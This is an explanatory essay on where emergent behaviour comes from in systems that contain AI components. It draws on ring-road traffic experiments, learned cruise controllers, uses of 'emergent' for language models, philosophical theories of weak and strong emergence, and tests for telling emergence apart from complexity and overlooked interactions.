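# Origins of emergent behaviour in systems that contain AI

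## What emergent behaviour means when part of a system has learned

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that a system shows as a whole but that its parts do not show on their own. Physicists use the term for magnets and fluids, biologists for ant colonies, and economists for markets. Machine-learning researchers now use it for language models, but often mean an ability that appeared without warning or that nobody set out to train. The term therefore covers several claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another.

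### A jam that no driver causes

Traffic is a simple example. In an experiment published in 2008, Yuki Sugiyama and other researchers from several Japanese universities put 22 cars on a single-lane circuit 230 metres round, or about ten metres per car. The drivers kept to a steady 30 km/h. The track had no bottleneck, yet a wave of braking formed and travelled backwards around the ring. Some cars almost stopped, while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front, according to *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*, a news item in the mathematics magazine *Plus*. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports that traffic flowed evenly at first and jammed after roughly ten minutes.

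A traffic jam can form without a careless driver. Someone drifts slightly too close to the next car and touches the brake. The driver behind reacts a moment late and has to brake a little harder, and so does the one after that. When the cars are far apart, the gaps absorb the disturbance. Above a critical density, the disturbance grows from car to car until somebody stops.

We can describe this at two levels. The component level covers the parts and their rules, which here are the cars, the drivers and how hard each driver brakes at a given gap. The system level covers what the whole does, and here the natural thing to describe is the wave, which moves backwards while every car moves forwards. The wave continues even as the cars in it change, since cars keep joining it at the back and leaving it at the front.

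Because the wave depends on how people drive, changing how a few of them drive should weaken it. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the ring at 260 metres with 21 or 22 cars and automated the speed of one. They told the other drivers to close any gaps, so that nobody would smooth the traffic by accident. The automated car's rule was to hold a set speed near the traffic's average and slow down only when safety required it. Such a car lets a gap open when the car ahead speeds up, and uses up the gap when that car brakes.

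In the most successful run, a wave appeared after 79 seconds, and the team switched the controller on at 126 seconds. With the set speed at 7.5 metres per second, the spread of speeds across all the cars (the standard deviation) fell by 80.8%, fuel use fell by 42.5% and the flow of vehicles rose by 14.1%. These are best-case figures, because they compare the best 55 seconds of control with the first 47 seconds of the wave. A wave returned when the team raised the set speed to 8 metres per second, faster than the traffic could sustain, and again when the human driver took over. A second automatic controller, which estimated the average speed itself, cut the spread by 54.7% but slightly reduced the flow. A trained human following the same strategy without automation cut the spread by about half.

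Highway tests followed in November 2022 on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports another test of a hand-written rule, in which one car driving differently in one of four lanes reduced the oscillations among the vehicles around it. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports tests from the same week of controllers that had learned their rule from simulated traffic. The fleet running them reached 100 Nissan Rogues by that Friday.

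The highway evidence for the learned controllers is weaker than the ring evidence. Jang and colleagues could not observe the same morning's traffic without the automated cars, so they compared vehicles close behind an automated car with vehicles further back. Those close behind varied less in speed and burned less fuel on average. They also drove more slowly, because the automated cars open gaps by holding back, and the lower speed may account for some of the fuel difference. The team calls its findings preliminary, and its figure of about 9% better fuel economy comes from simulation. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) reports a fuel saving of over 15%, also in simulation, for wave-heavy traffic in which 4% of the cars are automated.

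### What changes when a component learns its rule

A system is AI-incorporated if at least one of its components learned its behaviour from data and works alongside ordinary software, hardware, people or other AI components. In the Nashville fleet, for example, a learned controller chose a speed, and ordinary code then limited it to between 20 and 73 mph and to no more than 15 mph below or 5 mph above the car's recent average. A server supplied information about traffic ahead, the car's own cruise control carried out the command, and people steered.

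The ring car had a rule that an engineer could read. With the two cars at equal speed, it held the set speed if the gap exceeded 6 metres, slowed as the gap shrank and commanded a stop at 4.5 metres. Any surprise had to come from how this rule interacted with the other drivers' behaviour. When a rule is learned, surprises can also come from inside the component. One controller that Jang and colleagues trained raised fuel economy by up to 23% in simulated congestion, but cut speeds by more than a quarter in free-flowing traffic. The team measured this by running the controller, and for road use they combined two controllers, one for speeds below 60 mph and another for speeds above.

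The learned rule in such a case is a neural network, a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. The weights start out random. Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. An algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes at once and repeats the process many times. Programmers choose the layout, the data and the loss but not the final weights, and a reader can learn very little from those weights about what the network will do.

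A large language model is a neural network trained on text, mostly by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The loss has no separate term for grammar, arithmetic or facts, so learning them lowers it only so far as they help the network predict the next token.

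Developers usually fine-tune such a model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's existing weights. Because many tasks share those weights, adjusting them for one task can change how the model performs others.

Reinforcement learning trains a network without example answers. The network, here called a policy, takes in a situation and outputs an action, and a formula or a judge returns a reward. Training aims to maximise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number no larger than 1, sets how much later rewards count. It does this by making actions that led to high totals more probable. For the cruise-control version that drove in Nashville, the reward penalised fuel use, hard acceleration, departures from the speed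 that the server suggested, and gaps that were too short or too long. None of these terms measures waves, but the controller damps them because smoother driving earns a higher reward.

This history also affects whether "emergent" is the right word. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) distinguish two kinds of emergence. In knowledge-out emergence, many simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behaviour through their interactions, as molecules do in a fluid. In knowledge-in emergence, the complexity comes from a rich environment that has shaped each part individually, as it does in brains, economies and language models. The jam on the ring is close to the first kind, although drivers are more complex than molecules. A trained network clearly belongs to the second, so a sceptic can always reply that the system learned the behaviour from data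 that already contained it, and that the behaviour therefore did not emerge.

### Four uses of the word

The best-known use of "emergent" in writing about language models dates from 2022, when Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Scores on such an ability stay near zero as models grow, then climb steeply. The models' loss, by contrast, falls smoothly and predictably with scale. Researchers disagree about how much of the steepness remains when the scoring method changes.

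Other researchers call an ability emergent when a model was not explicitly trained for it. Krakauer and colleagues cite studies that use the word this way for numerical understanding, analogical reasoning and legal reasoning. Under this definition, an ability can be emergent even if it improves steadily from the smallest model to the largest. The word "explicitly" is the weak part of the definition, because training can reward a skill that nobody set as a goal. A model that predicts text well has to predict the text of worked sums and legal opinions too, so its training rewards numerical and legal skills.

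Krakauer and colleagues put the third use under the same heading, but it deserves separate treatment because it needs different evidence. In this use, what emerges is a world model, an internal representation of the situation that the text is about. For example, a network trained only on lists of moves in a board game might come to track the positions of the pieces in its internal activity, even though nobody trained it to represent the board. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out whether it has a world model, because it might produce legal moves, and so score well on tests, by some cruder method.

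All three uses are newer than the one familiar to physicists and philosophers, in which a property is emergent if the whole has it and the parts lack it. *Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025) makes this novelty the defining characteristic. For example, a piece of gold is shiny, but a gold atom is not. A total, such as the combined weight of 22 cars, is instead a resultant property because it follows straightforwardly from the weights of the parts. Within the older use, philosophers also distinguish weak emergence, where the behaviour can be derived from the parts only by simulating them, from strong emergence, where no knowledge of the parts would be enough to derive it.

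CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses "emergent" in the older sense, for a system whose behaviour is hard to predict from its parts. It concludes that every ability a neural network acquires is emergent, since people design only the structure and the training algorithm. Krakauer and colleagues say that a claim of emergence needs a coarse-graining, a small set of summary variables that predicts what the system will do without reference to the details underneath, as fluid dynamics uses pressure and ignores individual molecules. They argue that very few of the features people call emergent in language models meet this standard, and that "learning" or "compression" describes most of them adequately. The two conclusions are compatible because they rest on different definitions. However, CSET's definition covers every ability, so it can't be used to identify the ones that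 need special explanation.

Three-digit addition shows how much the uses of "emergent" differ. In results that Krakauer and colleagues cite, a model with 6 billion parameters (roughly, its weights) answered 1% of such sums correctly, one with 13 billion answered 8%, and one with 175 billion answered 80%. This is a clear example of an emergent ability by the 2022 definition. But CSET recounts that when researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the improvement with scale became smooth. The ability still counts as emergent under the second use, because the model was trained to predict the next token, not to add. The older use does not depend on the scoring either, because the network can add although no single weight can. But a pocket calculator also meets that test, since none of its transistors can add, and Krakauer and colleagues class a calculator's functions as engineered.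 They would want evidence that the language model has a compact internal procedure for addition, which a score of 80% does not provide.

### Cause, surprise and level of description

Much of the confusion comes from failing to separate what produced a behaviour, why nobody predicted it, and whether it needs its own level of description. The first depends on the system and its history. The second depends on what the people studying the system knew and thought to measure, so the answer can change even if the system doesn't. The third depends on whether system-level variables predict things that would be infeasible to track part by part. McKenzie similarly notes that nobody has established that unpredictability or discontinuity is necessary or sufficient for novelty.

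The people who built the track expected the ring-road jam, because mathematical models of traffic already produced such waves and the experiment was a physical test of them. The jam can still be described at its own level, because the position and speed of the wave predict the next minute of traffic better than a list of which drivers are braking.

By contrast, nobody foresaw a fault in the Nashville test, but once someone noticed it, the explanation took one sentence and used only terms already in the design. The engineers wanted the controller active only on the westbound side, and their first code determined a car's direction by checking whether its latest GPS reading was further along than the one before. In standstill traffic, which the controller was meant to handle, GPS noise sometimes made cars appear to go backwards, and the code classified them as not westbound. The team fixed the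 fault by comparing the last ten positions with a map of the road.

A language model's ability to add is harder to classify. It came from training on text, and it was surprising partly because the scoring gave no credit for near misses. Whether it has its own level of description depends on what the weights do when the model adds.

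## Philosophical accounts of where new properties come from

Philosophers proposed sources for emergent properties long before neural networks existed, and several of their proposals reappear in arguments about language models. They disagree about what a whole adds to its parts: effects that are not the sum of the parts' separate effects, laws that hold only for certain arrangements, causal powers of its own, or merely consequences too complex to derive by any short method.

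### Effects that do not add up

John Stuart Mill gave an early account in *A System of Logic* (1843). An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* explains that Mill distinguished two ways in which causes act together. In the mechanical way, the joint effect is the sum of the effects each cause would have alone, as when two forces push on the same ball. In the chemical way, the joint effect is not that sum. For example, sodium hydroxide and hydrochloric acid react to give salt and water, which is nothing like the sum of the effects of a base and an acid. Mill called effects that add up homopathic and effects that don't heteropathic, and he thought chemistry and biology were full of heteropathic effects.

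Mill thought that the new laws governing living bodies supplement the laws of mechanics without breaking them. If some force arose only in living tissue, Newton's F = ma would still hold, and F would include the extra force.

Failing to add up is a weaker condition than it may seem, because effects that don't add can still be easy to calculate from a known rule. One common type of unit in a neural network sums its weighted inputs, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A weighted input of 2 alone gives 2, and one of −3 alone gives 0. Together they sum to −1, so the unit outputs 0 rather than the 2 that adding the separate outputs would give.

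In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), C. D. Broad considered a whole made of parts A, B and C in a particular arrangement. He called a property of this whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, "even in theory", from complete knowledge of A, B and C on their own or in other arrangements. The parts and their arrangement still fix the property, since it appears whenever they combine in that way. But the law that links them to the property is a basic law of nature, which Broad called a trans-ordinal law, and it doesn't follow from any law about simpler things. He imagined a mathematical archangel who knows everything about the lower level and can calculate without limit. Even the archangel would have to observe an actual example of the whole before discovering the law. After that, anybody could use it to make predictions, like any other law.

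Mill and Broad both drew on chemistry to support their case. Quantum mechanics weakened that case by giving physicists a general account of how electrons and nuclei combine, from which they could begin to calculate chemical bonds. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* says that emergentism's popularity began to wane shortly after Broad wrote, as quantum chemistry and molecular biochemistry eroded the boundaries between levels.

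Broad's definition still stood, but its best examples no longer fit it. The properties in those examples had seemed impossible to deduce, when in fact nobody had deduced them yet. Some philosophers now question how completely physics accounts for chemistry, so the episode doesn't prove that every such deduction will succeed. But it does mean that a claim that a property can't be deduced even in principle needs more support than the fact that nobody has deduced it so far.

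### What is left for the whole to cause?

Later philosophers used the idea of supervenience to state more exactly how wholes depend on parts. System-level properties supervene on component-level properties if two systems can't differ at the system level without also differing at the component level. The jam on the ring road supervenes on the cars, because two rings whose cars have identical positions and speeds can't differ in whether they contain a jam. Jaegwon Kim's 1984 version, strong supervenience, says that anything with a system-level property F also has some component-level property G, and that anything with G must have F. This "must" is usually absolute for weak emergence, but for strong emergence it holds only given the laws of nature, so a world with different laws could contain the same parts without the emergent property.

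Downward causation is the influence of a whole on its own parts. People say that a traffic jam makes a driver brake, although the gap to the next car and that car's speed already account for the braking. Defenders of strong emergence make a stronger claim, that the property of the whole acts on the parts directly rather than through other parts. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau calls such a power "uncomfortably like magic". He also complains that defenders of strong emergence keep citing the same few scientific papers, which were then about 25 years old.

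Kim turned the unease into an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, following Jessica Wilson, as five claims that lead to an unwelcome conclusion:

1. **Dependence.** An emergent property occurs only when some base property occurs, and the base guarantees it by law.
2. **Reality.** Emergent properties are real.
3. **Efficacy.** They cause things.
4. **Distinctness.** They are not identical to their base properties.
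5. **Closure.** Every lower-level physical effect has a purely lower-level physical cause.

Suppose a woman's thirst causes her arm to reach for a glass. By Dependence, her thirst has a base, some state of her brain. By Closure, the movement of her arm has a purely physical cause, and that brain state is the obvious candidate. But by Distinctness, the thirst and the brain state are two different things, so the movement has two causes, each sufficient on its own. Two people throwing rocks might happen to hit the same target at the same moment, but here the coincidence would occur every time anybody acted on a thought.

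The problem remains even if thirst causes only other mental states, such as relief. Relief requires its own brain state, and whatever physically causes that brain state also brings about the relief. Kim found such systematic double causation implausible, so he gave up Distinctness and concluded that the thirst is identical to the physical state.

Eliminativists instead deny Reality. Epiphenomenalists deny Efficacy, so they treat thirst as a by-product with no effects. Strong emergentists commonly deny Closure, which commits them to physical effects that lower-level causes don't fully explain. In a 1992 study of emergentism, Brian McLaughlin found "not a scintilla of evidence" for any such new powers or laws.

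Weak emergentists keep all five claims and argue that the two causes don't compete. In one version, this particular episode of thirst is the same event as a particular brain event, so there is only one cause, even though thirst in general is not the same as any one type of brain state. In another version, which Wilson and Sydney Shoemaker developed, thirst has some of the brain state's causal powers and no others. Had the woman's neurons fired slightly differently, she would still have been thirsty and would still have reached for the glass. Her thirst is therefore a better candidate than the exact brain state for what made the difference.

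I think these replies adequately defend system-level explanation, but they do so by giving the emergent property no causal power that its base lacks. A critic can fairly ask why the property should then count as an addition to the world.

### Consequences that only a simulation reveals

Bedau looks for the novelty in how the behaviour of the whole follows from that of the parts. In his account, the parts of a system S change according to a rule D, and the system's external conditions are its starting state plus anything that enters from outside or happens by chance. Bedau calls a system-level state weakly emergent if it "can be derived from D and S's external conditions but only by simulation", which means applying the rule one step at a time. By contrast, an astronomer can calculate where an idealised planet orbiting a single star will be in a thousand years without working through every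 day in between.

His main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead, and each cell has eight neighbours. Only two rules apply at each step. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbours or more than three.

Some patterns in Conway's Game of Life can be predicted with almost no simulation. A square block of four living cells never changes, because each cell has three living neighbours and survives, while no cell outside the block has the three it would need to come alive. A five-cell pattern called the glider returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Simulating those four steps is therefore enough to work out where an undisturbed glider will be after four million.

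The R-pentomino also has five cells. Three form a vertical bar, one is to the left of the middle cell, and one is to the right of the top cell. The first step is easy to work out by hand. The middle cell has four living neighbours and dies. The other four cells survive, and the empty cells directly above and below the left-hand cell come alive, so the pattern now has six living cells.

After 100 steps the pattern includes five blocks, a glider and some unstable clusters. By step 150 there are two gliders but only three blocks. Bedau says that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether the number of living cells will grow for ever is to run the pattern. It settles down after 1,103 steps into a stable state that fits a region of 51 by 109 cells.

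People can still discover laws about such a system. Usually only a run can show whether a random starting grid will quickly produce a glider, but after many runs an observer can say how often it happens. Bedau compares this to empirical science, in which researchers find regularities by observation even when they can't derive them.

Norman Packard's model of evolving agents is a more lifelike example. The agents search a simulated world for resources, and their genes control how they respond to their surroundings. In one version, an extra gene sets each agent's mutation rate. The program does not specify a best rate for the population. In typical runs, mutation rates fell until they clustered between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the population gathered resources more efficiently as the rates fell. When the experimenters scrambled all the behavioural genes at step 333,333, mutation rates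 rose sharply, then fell again as the agents readapted. Bedau and his collaborators explain this as a balance between keeping useful genes and trying new ones. They had predicted the general pattern, so, like the jam on the ring road, it was not a surprise.

### Deducible in principle

David Chalmers, in *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), defines the contrast between weak and strong emergence differently. He calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it can't be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected given the lower-level principles. He also insists on keeping the two concepts apart in a later chapter, *Strong and weak emergence* (2006). Gliders are weakly emergent on his account, since Conway's rules entail them but don't make them obvious. The glider's motion is a poor example for Bedau, because four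 steps are enough to derive all of its later motion. Chalmers's definition of weak emergence depends on what the observer expects, while Bedau's depends on which derivations exist.

Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. He argues that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains still could not deduce what it is like to see red. He also finds it coherent to imagine a physical duplicate of our world without any consciousness. If he is right, linking brains to experience takes extra laws of nature, much like Broad's. He does not see chemistry as a clear case, because someone who knew where every atom was at every moment could plausibly work out where the molecules were, even without deriving the laws of chemistry from those of physics. Both arguments about consciousness are contested, and they concern what experience is like rather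 than what a system does.

Sean Carroll, a physicist, and Achyth Parola try to replace words like "unexpected" with objective features of theories. In *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024), they treat a theory as a set of possible states plus a rule for how states change. Write E for the rule that moves the detailed state a forward in time, F for the rule that moves the summary forward, and Φ for the map that turns a detailed state into a summary. The system-level theory emerges if

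Φ(E(a)) = F(Φ(a)),

at least approximately and within some range of conditions. Summarising first and then predicting gives the same answer as predicting first and then summarising. This is a demanding condition, because throwing away information usually ruins prediction. The types they distinguish differ in how the levels are related.

| Type | How the system level relates to the parts | Example |
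|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | A summary predicts the future; the detailed theory needs no division into parts | Classical motion from quantum mechanics |
| 1a, direct | Each larger unit consists of particular smaller ones, and a short formula gives the summary | The Earth's centre of mass |
| 1b, incompressible | As in 1a, but specifying the summary takes something close to a list of cases | A glider in the Game of Life |
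| 2, nonlocal | The parts fix the summary, but only through widely scattered parts | A treaty between states |
| 3, augmented | The system level has extra variables that the parts do not fix | No established case; some theories of consciousness |

Types 0 to 2 are forms of weak emergence, and Type 3 is close to strong emergence. "Incompressible" here refers to how hard a behaviour is to describe, whereas Bedau is concerned with how hard it is to derive. A glider is hard to define compactly but easy to predict. The number of living cells in the R-pentomino is easy to define, but finding that number at step 1,103 takes a long calculation. Anyone who claims that a behaviour is irreducible should therefore specify whether it is hard to describe or hard to derive.

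Carroll and Parola explain why strong emergence is hard to combine with a successful theory of the parts. Such a theory makes predictions about any collection of those parts. If the predictions are right, the behaviour of the collection follows from the theory. If they are wrong, the natural conclusion is that the theory was wrong or incomplete. Type 3 is their attempt to avoid this problem. The next state of each part would depend on the part itself, its neighbours, and a further term containing the new variables. This term would be zero when only a few parts interact, so experiments on small numbers of particles would never detect it. They regard this as coherent, but say that current physics gives no reason to expect it and many reasons to doubt it.

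Under Type 2, they allow for something milder, which they call counterfeit downward causation. The parts together still determine everything that happens, but if each part's behaviour depends on the state of the entire system, an observer may think that the whole is controlling its parts.

### Is weak emergence only a name for ignorance?

If a behaviour counts as weakly emergent because nobody can derive it without a simulation, it would stop counting once someone found another way to derive it. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection of this sort from Wilson, who argued in 2013 that Bedau's concept can only be about knowledge. Carroll and Parola similarly worry that a behaviour may seem impossible to derive only because nobody has derived it yet.

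Bedau anticipated the objection. On his account, a shorter derivation counts if it exists, even if nobody has found it. A being with unlimited computing speed would still have to run the R-pentomino, though she would do it faster than we do.

He supports part of this with a proof. Patterns in the Game of Life can act as logic gates, which can be combined to carry out any computation that a computer can. Alan Turing showed that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so no method can decide, for every Life pattern, whether it will ever stabilise. Greater human ability or further research would not remove this limit.

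However, the proof covers Life patterns as a class, not the R-pentomino in particular. Bedau hedges about that pattern because his only evidence is that nobody knows a shortcut. The ignorance objection therefore fails against weak emergence in general but still has force against many individual claims of it. Those claims are provisional, as Broad's claims about chemistry turned out to be.

Some philosophers and scientists think the Game of Life supports a stronger conclusion. Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes use Turing's result to argue for strong emergence in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*. Schmickl (2022) argues in *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence* that some large-scale properties of Life should count as strongly emergent because no model of the individual cells can explain them in advance.

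Much depends on whether a simulation counts as an explanation. The rules of Conway's Game of Life and the starting grid determine the state of every cell at every step, and anyone can calculate that state by running the rules for long enough. Turing's result limits what a general method can establish about the endless future of arbitrary patterns. It doesn't show that any cell departs from the rules, or that a new law takes effect when a pattern gets large. Strong emergence, in both Chalmers's and Broad's versions, requires new laws.

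### Trained networks

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík applies these ideas to language models in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). He starts by contrasting the simple arithmetic of each unit with an ability such as recognising cats, which is spread across the weights. Such an ability depends on the units' nonlinear functions. If every layer only added and multiplied by fixed numbers, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single layer, and the network could not learn complicated patterns.

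Havlík adds that training is extremely sensitive to its starting point. He cites a 2021 study in which Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single initial weight by about one part in ten billion could have the same effect as choosing all the starting weights afresh. He concludes that nobody can deduce a model's abilities from its units, or work backwards from the abilities to the units. He suggests that Bedau's idea applies, though "realisation" is a better word than "simulation", because the only way to learn what abilities training will produce is to train the model. He therefore thinks the real source of emergence is the network's internal dynamics, which arguments about scale and scoring leave out.

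Bedau's account plausibly describes training. The training algorithm corresponds to his rule D, and the starting weights, the data and the random choices correspond to the external conditions. No known formula derives a model's abilities from these, but nobody has proved that there can't be one, so the claim about training is as provisional as the one about the R-pentomino. The account also allows for forecasting. Researchers found the predictable link between scale and loss by training many models, much as an observer of Life finds out how often gliders appear.

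His other premises provide less support. The pocket calculator is nonlinear too, and its ability to add also belongs to no single part. The sensitivity result is about which network a training run produces. If runs with very different final weights all learn to recognise cats, the ability doesn't depend on which of these networks training produces, so the sensitivity can't explain it.

Once a model is trained, producing one token takes a fixed series of calculations, so deriving a single output means doing those calculations once. An ability covers many outputs. The claim that a model can add three-digit numbers, for example, covers all 810,000 ordered pairs of them. If researchers could establish that claim only by running the model on every pair, the ability would be a good candidate for weak emergence. If they instead found a procedure in the weights that they could show to be correct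 addition, they would have a shorter derivation, and the ability would no longer meet Bedau's definition. The same discovery would count in favour of emergence by the standard of Krakauer and colleagues.

In 1990 notes attached to his 2002 paper, Chalmers proposed that emergence occurs when simple mechanisms, combined in simple ways, produce complex and interesting behaviour. He counted neural networks as examples, but not ordinary business programs, whose complexity comes from the intricate structure that programmers gave them. A modern language model fits neither description neatly, because its units are simple and its layout is regular, but its billions of weights are as specific as any program.

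There is very little support for strong emergence in trained networks. Havlík concedes that a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic and gives the same output for the same input. A chatbot's answers vary because its software uses random numbers to pick tokens, and sometimes because the hardware rounds numbers slightly differently from run to run. Someone who recorded the random numbers and the rounding could repeat the calculation on another machine and get the same answer. Kim's Closure, which is controversial for brains, holds for the program by design, since the weights and the activity in one layer are enough to produce the activity in the next. An extra variable of Type 3 would have to make the machine's output differ from the calculated one, and an engineer who saw such a difference would look for a fault.

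This argument covers only what a network does, so it doesn't settle whether a network could be conscious. A strongly emergent quality of the kind Chalmers describes might leave every output unchanged. The argument also applies only to components whose rules are completely known. Carroll and Parola suggest that augmented emergence might be more natural where the parts are themselves complex, such as cells or people, and many systems that contain AI include people. But nobody has a complete theory of how each person in such a system will act, so when a prediction about the whole fails, missing facts about those people are a much more likely cause than a new law.

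## Telling emergence from complexity and from unanticipated interaction

Disputes about particular systems are usually about whether a behaviour is emergent at all, or whether the system is merely complicated or its designers missed something. They seldom depend on strong emergence. Researchers have proposed several criteria for settling them, but these sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

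### Sums and complicated machines

Resultant properties, such as total weight, are the easiest to exclude. The flow of light traffic is also resultant. If the 22 cars from the ring-road experiment drove round a circuit ten times as long, they would rarely get in each other's way. At 30 km/h, about 290 cars would pass any given point in an hour, a figure found by multiplying the number of cars per kilometre by their speed. *Emergence in artificial life* (Gershenson, 2022) treats the flow of low-density traffic as non-emergent because the behaviour of the drivers describes it fully. The same cars and drivers jam when they have only ten metres each, so it makes more sense to ask whether a behaviour is emergent under given conditions than whether a system is emergent.

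A system can also be complicated without being emergent. A bank's accounting software may contain millions of instructions, but programmers wrote them for known purposes and expect to trace any odd result to the instructions responsible. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère complained of a double standard in which programmers debug an accounting program that goes wrong, but researchers who see a society of simulated creatures do something surprising may record "emergent behavior" without looking for the cause.

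In Gershenson's account, complexity arises when interactions between components produce new information, while emergence is information present at one scale but not another. He treats emergence as a matter of degree and asks when it is useful to call something emergent, rather than whether emergence exists independently of observers.

To measure it, he uses Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If a process has n possible outcomes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its entropy in bits is

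H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ).

Gershenson scores emergence from 0 to 1 by dividing the entropy, H, by its largest possible value, which is log₂ n for n possible outcomes. A fair coin has the maximum entropy for two outcomes, 1 bit, so a series of fair coin tosses scores 1. A process that always gives the same outcome, such as a coin that always lands heads, has an entropy of 0 and scores 0. He accepts this because he regards self-organisation as the opposite of emergence and defines it as 1 minus the emergence score. But a measure that ranks coin tosses highest can't distinguish a new pattern from noise.

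### Design, observation and surprise

Ronald and his colleagues wanted a working test like Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which relies on a human judge instead of a definition. Theirs has three conditions:

1. Design: a designer built the system by describing local interactions between its components, in a language L1.
2. Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes what the running system does as a whole, in a language L2.
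3. Surprise: L1 and L2 are different languages, and the link between the design and the behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who therefore feels surprise.

The test requires the observer to know the design, so it excludes surprises that come from not having read the design. Most accounting bugs would fail the test, since the link between the code and the behaviour becomes obvious once the programmer finds the faulty line.

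The authors tried the test on four well-known systems from artificial life, the field that builds simulations and robots with lifelike behaviour.

| System | What the designer specified (L1) | What the observer describes (L2) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wasps | Where a wasp places a brick, given the bricks near it | Nests that resemble those of real wasps | Emergent |
| Langton's ant | On a black cell, paint it white and turn left; on a white cell, paint it black and turn right | After tens of thousands of moves, a repeating "highway" that extends for ever | Emergent |
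| Simulated birds | Avoid crowding, match the neighbours' heading, stay near them | A flock that parts around an obstacle and reunites | Emergent in 1987, arguably no longer |
| Wall-following robot | Avoid obstacles, seek walls | A robot that travels alongside a wall | Not emergent |

The robot shows what the surprise condition adds. Its inventor, Luc Steels, called wall-following emergent because neither of the robot's two behaviours senses or uses its distance from the wall. For Steels, a behaviour was emergent if observers needed a new category to describe the whole. Ronald and colleagues agree that the two languages differ, but point out that anyone who knows the two behaviours can readily deduce the result. One behaviour steers the robot towards walls and the other steers it away, so the robot runs alongside them.

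The simulated birds show a drawback of the surprise condition. The 1987 program hasn't changed, but its technique became common in computer graphics, and people who use it every day are no longer surprised by it. Ronald and colleagues accept that whether a behaviour counts as emergent depends on how sophisticated the observer is. Two people can therefore watch the same system, disagree about whether it is emergent, and both be right. A behaviour can also stop being emergent once it has been explained well.

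They suggest two ways to limit this problem. The observer can consider how long the surprise lasts, which indicates how much work it takes to understand how the design produces the behaviour. Researchers can also write down what they expect before they run the system, so that others can check whether the behaviour was unexpected, although this record is still evidence about the people who made the forecast.

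In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) applied the test to neural networks that recognise handwritten characters. They treated the units, layout and weights as the design language, and the matching of patterns to characters as the observation language. They judged the networks emergent because an observer who knows every weight still can't fully explain how a network classifies a character that was not in its training data, or predict the answer without running the exact calculation. The design condition fits these networks less well than the wasps, because the designer did not choose the weights.

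Ronald and Sipper also distinguish the surprise of engineers who use learned components from ordinary surprise. In one example, an engineer evolves a robot to clear litter from office floors, using an algorithm that keeps and varies the best performers. The robot picks up 72% of the items, and the customer is happy. The engineer expected it to work, but can't explain its strange routes in terms of its sensors and motors. Ronald and Sipper call this "unsurprising surprise", and contrast it with a mail cart that follows lines painted on the floor, whose path the engineer can predict from geometry. They recommend that companies review their testing much more strictly for any product that contains an emergent technology, because they have no established theory for working out where its behaviour stops being reliable. I think this is the best use for the emergence test. Its dependence on the observer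 does no harm here, because a company deciding how much to test a product needs to know what its own engineers can't predict.

### Overlooked requirements and overlooked interactions

In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, the computer scientist John Rushby studies failures in systems whose components all work as intended. Even after engineers have verified every component and proved that the design has every property they asked for, the system may fail in one of two ways.

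An overlooked requirement is a property that the system lacks and that nobody thought to ask for. The engineers proved properties P, Q and R, but people also care about another property, S. If the engineers had tried to prove S, they would have found the problem. Such properties are easy to miss when they have no meaning for individual components. Rushby cites Black and Koopman's observation that a self-driving car's safety goal may use the word "collision", a concept that has no meaning for its brakes or steering.

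In an overlooked interaction, the engineers did ask for the property. Rushby writes the situation like this, where ‖ means "running together with" and ⊢ means "guarantees":

A ‖ B ⊢ P and A ‖ C ⊢ Q, yet A ‖ B ‖ C ⊬ P.

The engineers showed that components A and B together guarantee property P, and that A and C together guarantee property Q. But some behaviour of C, perhaps a way it can fail, affects how A and B work together. When all three run, P no longer holds, even though A and B behave correctly and C still does everything that Q requires. Checking components in pairs is therefore not enough. Rushby says this is why the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

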